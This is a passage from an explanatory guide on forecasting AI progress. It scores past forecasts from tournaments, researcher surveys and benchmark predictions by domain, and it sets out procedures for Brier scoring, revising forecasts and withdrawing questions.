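- **Does the forecast need a level or a rate?** If it needs a level, a small test in the new domain is worth more than a long record from another one.
- **Which stage does the trend describe?** A trend in test scores helps to date only the capability stage.
- **Have the same releases improved both applications?** If several new models raised scores on software but not on the job in question, the software trend is a poor guide.
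- **Who or what checks the work?** The forecaster should find out how long a check takes, what share of errors it catches, and whether it happens before any harm.
- **What does each additional user require?** If the answer includes a vehicle, a laboratory or a trained person, production may grow far more slowly than capability.
- **Why does this trend have good data?** People often measure what is already improving, so a well-documented domain may be faster than a typical one.
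- **How far ahead is the forecast?** If it looks further ahead than the borrowed record goes back, the range should include a much slower rate.
- **Does the forecaster's track record come from the same field?** Errors in forecasting tournaments differ by field, so success with software is weak evidence of skill with medicine.
- **What result would show that the trend has not carried over?** For computer use, the forecaster could write down the score expected in six months and return to the domain's own data if the result falls well short.

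## Scoring and updating forecasts across applications

Someone who has forecast several applications for a few years will have a mixed record, and a single average score won't show where the mistakes are. Past forecasts covering many subjects show how much errors can differ between fields.

### Too cautious about AI, too hopeful about hydrogen

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 172 questions covered topics from AI to nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

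AI did much better than the forecasters expected on four of these questions. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of contest mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
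| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each result counts as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' average Brier score on these forecasts is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

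The superforecasters answered questions about both AI and hydrogen, so a general habit of caution or optimism about technology can't explain their errors. If they had learned from the AI results to expect faster progress everywhere, their hydrogen forecasts would have become worse, so each field has to be corrected separately.

The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Over all the questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, but that figure does not reflect how the experts' relative accuracy varied by field.

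One plausible reason for the opposite errors is that developers can raise a test score with better software and more computing power, while hydrogen and carbon capture need new industrial plants. But this explanation rests on six results, and the four AI results all depended on the same improvement in language models.

### Simple rules and group medians

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares forecasters with two simple rules. "No change" predicts that the latest value will stay the same, and trend extrapolation predicts that the recent rate of change will continue. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule, but they did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

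The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. "No change" would have been a terrible forecast for the AI tests. Its overall success therefore depended on the mix of questions, which is another reason to make the comparison within each field.

The group's median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. A median works well when some people guess too high and others too low, but it can't remove an error that most of the group shares. The median forecasts for hydrogen were still far too optimistic. There was weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than a forecast of "no change", and no evidence that they were more accurate than assuming the trend would continue.

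Accuracy on the 38 questions was also unrelated to people's views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A good short-term record is therefore little help in choosing between long-term forecasts.

### Six tasks from the 2016 survey of AI researchers

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks and jobs (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). For a job such as surgery, respondents estimated when machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used them.

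| Task or job | Year with a 50% chance | Status in late 2026 | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation as good as an untrained bilingual person's | 2024 | Achieved for most widely spoken languages | About right |
| A school history essay that earns high marks and passes plagiarism checks | 2026 | Achieved by about 2023 | About three years too late |
| Truck driving | 2027 | Driverless trucks run on a few US routes, and people still do most of the work | Probably too early |
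| A song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | Probably achieved | Probably slightly too late |
| Fiction good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2049 | No acknowledged best-seller, but AI writes fluent fiction | Probably much too late |
| Surgery | 2053 | Surgeons still operate; robots have done parts of operations alone on animal tissue | Too soon to tell |

The last two columns are judgements, because the survey had no resolution criteria and named no judge. The essay forecast, for example, is hard to score because plagiarism detectors looked for copied text in 2016, but many schools now use software that also looks for AI writing. An AI essay that passes the older check may fail the newer one.

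Whether a song is "good enough" for the Top 40 is just as hard to settle, since a song also needs promotion to reach the charts. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts as correct its own similar forecast that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's Top Hits of 2024. Its evidence is "Heart on My Sleeve" and a song that reached number 27 in Germany. A stricter judge would have marked the forecast wrong, because a person wrote and recorded "Heart on My Sleeve", using AI to imitate two famous singers, and reaching number 27 in Germany meets neither condition.

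About half of events should arrive before their 50% dates, so one early arrival does not show that a forecast was wrong. The pattern across applications is more informative. AI has met or beaten the forecast dates for writing, while the physical jobs look slower. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also report that researchers gave later dates for truck driving and surgery in the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in 2016.

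### How much the survey dates depend on method

Forecasts of when AI will write a best-selling book have shifted by several years between surveys. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, found that researchers surveyed in 2019 gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2034. According to The Decoder, the date was about 2038 in the next survey and about 2030 in the 2023 survey.

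Zhang and colleagues also give the date forecast in 2016 as 2059 rather than 2049. They combined individual answers differently, which probably explains the ten-year difference. Anyone scoring the forecast has to choose which date to use.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Half the respondents were asked for the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. For machines that outperform people at every task, the 50% date was 17 years away under the first wording and 34 years away under the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

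Mathematics produced the clearest error in the 2023 survey. The researchers gave a 50% chance that within 27 years AI could solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, without further human input. OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years later. If the chance was the same every year, a 50% chance within 27 years means a chance of

1 − 2^(−3/27) ≈ 7%

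within three years, for a Brier score of about 0.86.

Some expectations responded quickly to new evidence. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the average expected date for 32 tasks moved one year earlier. Because the surveys were more than a year apart, the expected wait shrank by more than two years. In July 2025, Katja Grace told AlexChalk in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 survey would be out soon.

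### One-year forecasts of test scores

Forecasters did much better over a single year. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to predict AI test scores and some wider effects for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 forecasters, most of whom expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2040.

The starting scores below include OpenAI's o3 model, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. About two-thirds of the forecasters answered after the announcement, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

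| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Forecast error | "No change" error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low | 0.52 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high | 9.2 points too low |
| Cybench, a cybersecurity test | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | 47 points too low |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low | 48.1 points too low |
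| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low | 16.7 points too low |

The median forecast beat a forecast of "no change" on every test, although only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but that was before a correction raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. Epoch AI suspects that many people did not extend the existing trend on Cybench. Some also thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model good at cybersecurity competitions might look dangerous.

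The same forecasters were less accurate about AI's wider effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. Many assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

The forecasters overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%. The actual figure was about 0.6%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

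The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Good forecasts of test results therefore did not guarantee good forecasts of revenue, opinion or risk.

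### FrontierMath's tiers and other overtaken forecasts

Scoring FrontierMath forecasts requires care because the benchmark's problems come in tiers of difficulty. The AI Digest forecast covered the original problems. Epoch AI launched Tier 4, a harder set, in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised Tier 4, and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated.

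The median forecast among LEAP's experts was that AI would score about 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. The question uses the April 2025 version of the benchmark, which predates Tier 4, so the 97.6% score on Tier 4 cannot resolve the forecast directly. But a model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems should score well above 75% on the easier ones. The median forecast was almost certainly too low, and AI probably passed it about four years early.

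Comparing a model's score with the share of problems that at least one model has solved would also be a mistake. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put that share at 57%. The figure combines the successes of many models over many attempts, so a single model's score at the time would have been lower.

Two other LEAP forecasts went out of date even faster. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the top score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so each problem is worth almost seven percentage points.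 The exact score is therefore unreliable, but the five-year forecast was still far too cautious.

In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Even if that length doubled only every seven months, the slower of METR's trends, it would reach about six hours in December.

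### A procedure for scoring by domain

Forecasters should group questions before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to find a group that looks unusually good or bad. Questions about robotaxi trips and software tests belong in different groups, and so do questions about test scores and revenue.

On the day of each forecast, the forecaster should also write down what two simple rules predict, one that assumes no change and one that assumes the trend will continue. For a yes-or-no question, each rule also needs a probability, which can come from how often it has been right in the past. The forecast can then be scored against both rules. A Brier score of 0.10 is poor if the no-change rule scored 0.02, and good if that rule scored 0.30.

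**Direction of each error.** Dividing the result by the forecast shows the size and direction of the error in a forecast quantity. This ratio is 30.4/16 = 1.9 for the AI revenue forecast and 7.50/4.50 = 1.7 for the superforecasters' hydrogen forecast. Revenue and the price of hydrogen were both higher than forecast, but a higher hydrogen price means slower progress, so the forecaster also has to record which direction counts as progress.

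**Count questions with a shared cause as fewer questions.** If n scores have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their average is about as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the tournament's four AI results are worth 1.6 independent ones. A shared cause could be a new general model, a regulator's decision or a shortage of chips, and it may affect several domains at once.

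The following example uses invented forecasts. The trend rule is a simple model that gives a probability based on recent growth.

| Question | Forecast | Trend rule | Outcome | Forecaster's Brier score | Trend rule's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis A | 10% | 70% | No | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Robotaxis B | 90% | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Robotaxis C | 20% | 60% | No | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Software tests A | 40% | 70% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.09 |
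| Software tests B | 35% | 60% | Yes | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Software tests C | 50% | 70% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| **Average for robotaxis** | | | | **0.02** | **0.29** |
| **Average for software tests** | | | | **0.34** | **0.11** |
| **Average for all six** | | | | **0.18** | **0.20** |

Overall, the forecaster scores better than both the trend rule and a constant answer of 50%, but the whole advantage comes from robotaxis. On software tests, the forecaster scores much worse than the trend rule and also worse than a constant 50%.

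The errors suggest that the forecaster's probabilities were too low for software but about right for robotaxis. The forecaster gave the three software events an average probability of 42%, and all of them happened. For robotaxis, the average was 40%, and one event in three happened. Raising every forecast would therefore make the robotaxi forecasts less accurate. The forecaster should give the trend more weight for software tests and keep the same method for robotaxis.

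Three questions are still weak evidence. If one new model caused all three software results and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, they provide only about as much evidence as 1.2 independent questions. A partial correction is therefore safer than a full one. For example, if past revenue forecasts were too low by a factor of 1.9, the forecaster could multiply the next one by the square root of 1.9, about 1.4, and check again a year later.

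The State of AI Report's record shows how easily small groups of predictions can mislead. The report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. By its own labels, 7 of 11 predictions about industry were hits, but only 3 of 8 about hardware. If the true hit rate were 48% in every category, a group of eight would still have three or fewer hits about 41% of the time. The predictions had no probabilities, so a miss counts the same whether the prediction was bold or supposedly safe.

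### When to revise a forecast

A forecaster should revise a forecast when new information would have changed the original answer. Examples include a new quarter of data, a change in the law, and a result outside the range expected for that date. Forecasters can also check open forecasts for slow changes during the regular reviews of the list of applications.

The size of the revision depends on how much more likely the new information is if the answer will be "Yes" than if it will be "No". The 40% forecast that California will have 20 million driverless taxi trips in the last quarter of 2030 has odds of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If a strong quarter of growth is twice as likely if the target will be met as if it will be missed, seeing one doubles the odds to 1.33, which is a probability of 57%. An enthusiastic announcement from the company should hardly change the forecast, because the company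 would probably make it in either case.

Some revisions need no calculation. A record score can't fall, so a forecaster whose median for 2030 is 33% has to raise it as soon as a model scores 33%, unless further progress by then is unlikely. The other forecasts in the same group also need review, since whatever made the first one too low may affect them too.

LEAP's panellists have mostly changed their minds slowly. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's effect on society after nine months, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer on the ten-point scale. Of the rest, 15% moved up and 11% moved down. Slow revision may be reasonable for a question about 2040, but a forecast of next year's test scores may need revising within weeks.

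Because the old forecast stays on record, a fair score weights each forecast by how long it was in force. If a forecaster says 40% for the first three-quarters of the period and 80% for the rest, and the event happens at the end, the score is

0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.28.

Scoring only the final 80% would give 0.04, and would reward the forecaster for waiting until the answer was nearly obvious.

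Deadlines can also penalise forecasters whose timing was nearly right. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question about whether an event will happen by 7 July, where the event happens on 14 July. A forecaster who gave a high probability scores badly despite being only a week out. Asking for probabilities at several dates reduces this problem, because the same forecaster does well on most of them.

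### When to withdraw a question

Organisers should withdraw a question only if nobody can still answer it as written. One question in the AI Digest survey was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, and the median forecast was 40%. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, so the organisers recorded no result for the question. Counting it as "No" would have given the median forecast a score of 0.16, even though nobody could observe the event any more.

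Faults in a test can also justify withdrawing a question. If 10% of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score about 90%, so a question about reaching 95% no longer measures ability. When the developer publishes a corrected version, opening a new question is better than carrying over the old forecasts, because forecasters were predicting scores on the original test.

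If a model has passed the question's threshold on a saturated test, the question should close early as "Yes" and be scored. Withdrawing it would remove from the record the errors of everyone who expected slower progress.

Withdrawn questions need to stay in the published record, with their forecasts and the reason for withdrawal. Readers can then check whether most of them come from one domain, or whether the forecaster was about to score badly on them. The question's judge, not the forecaster, should decide whether to withdraw it. In the AI Digest survey, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project both decided how questions resolved and made forecasts, so he kept his name off the leaderboard to at least avoid public credit for a high rank.
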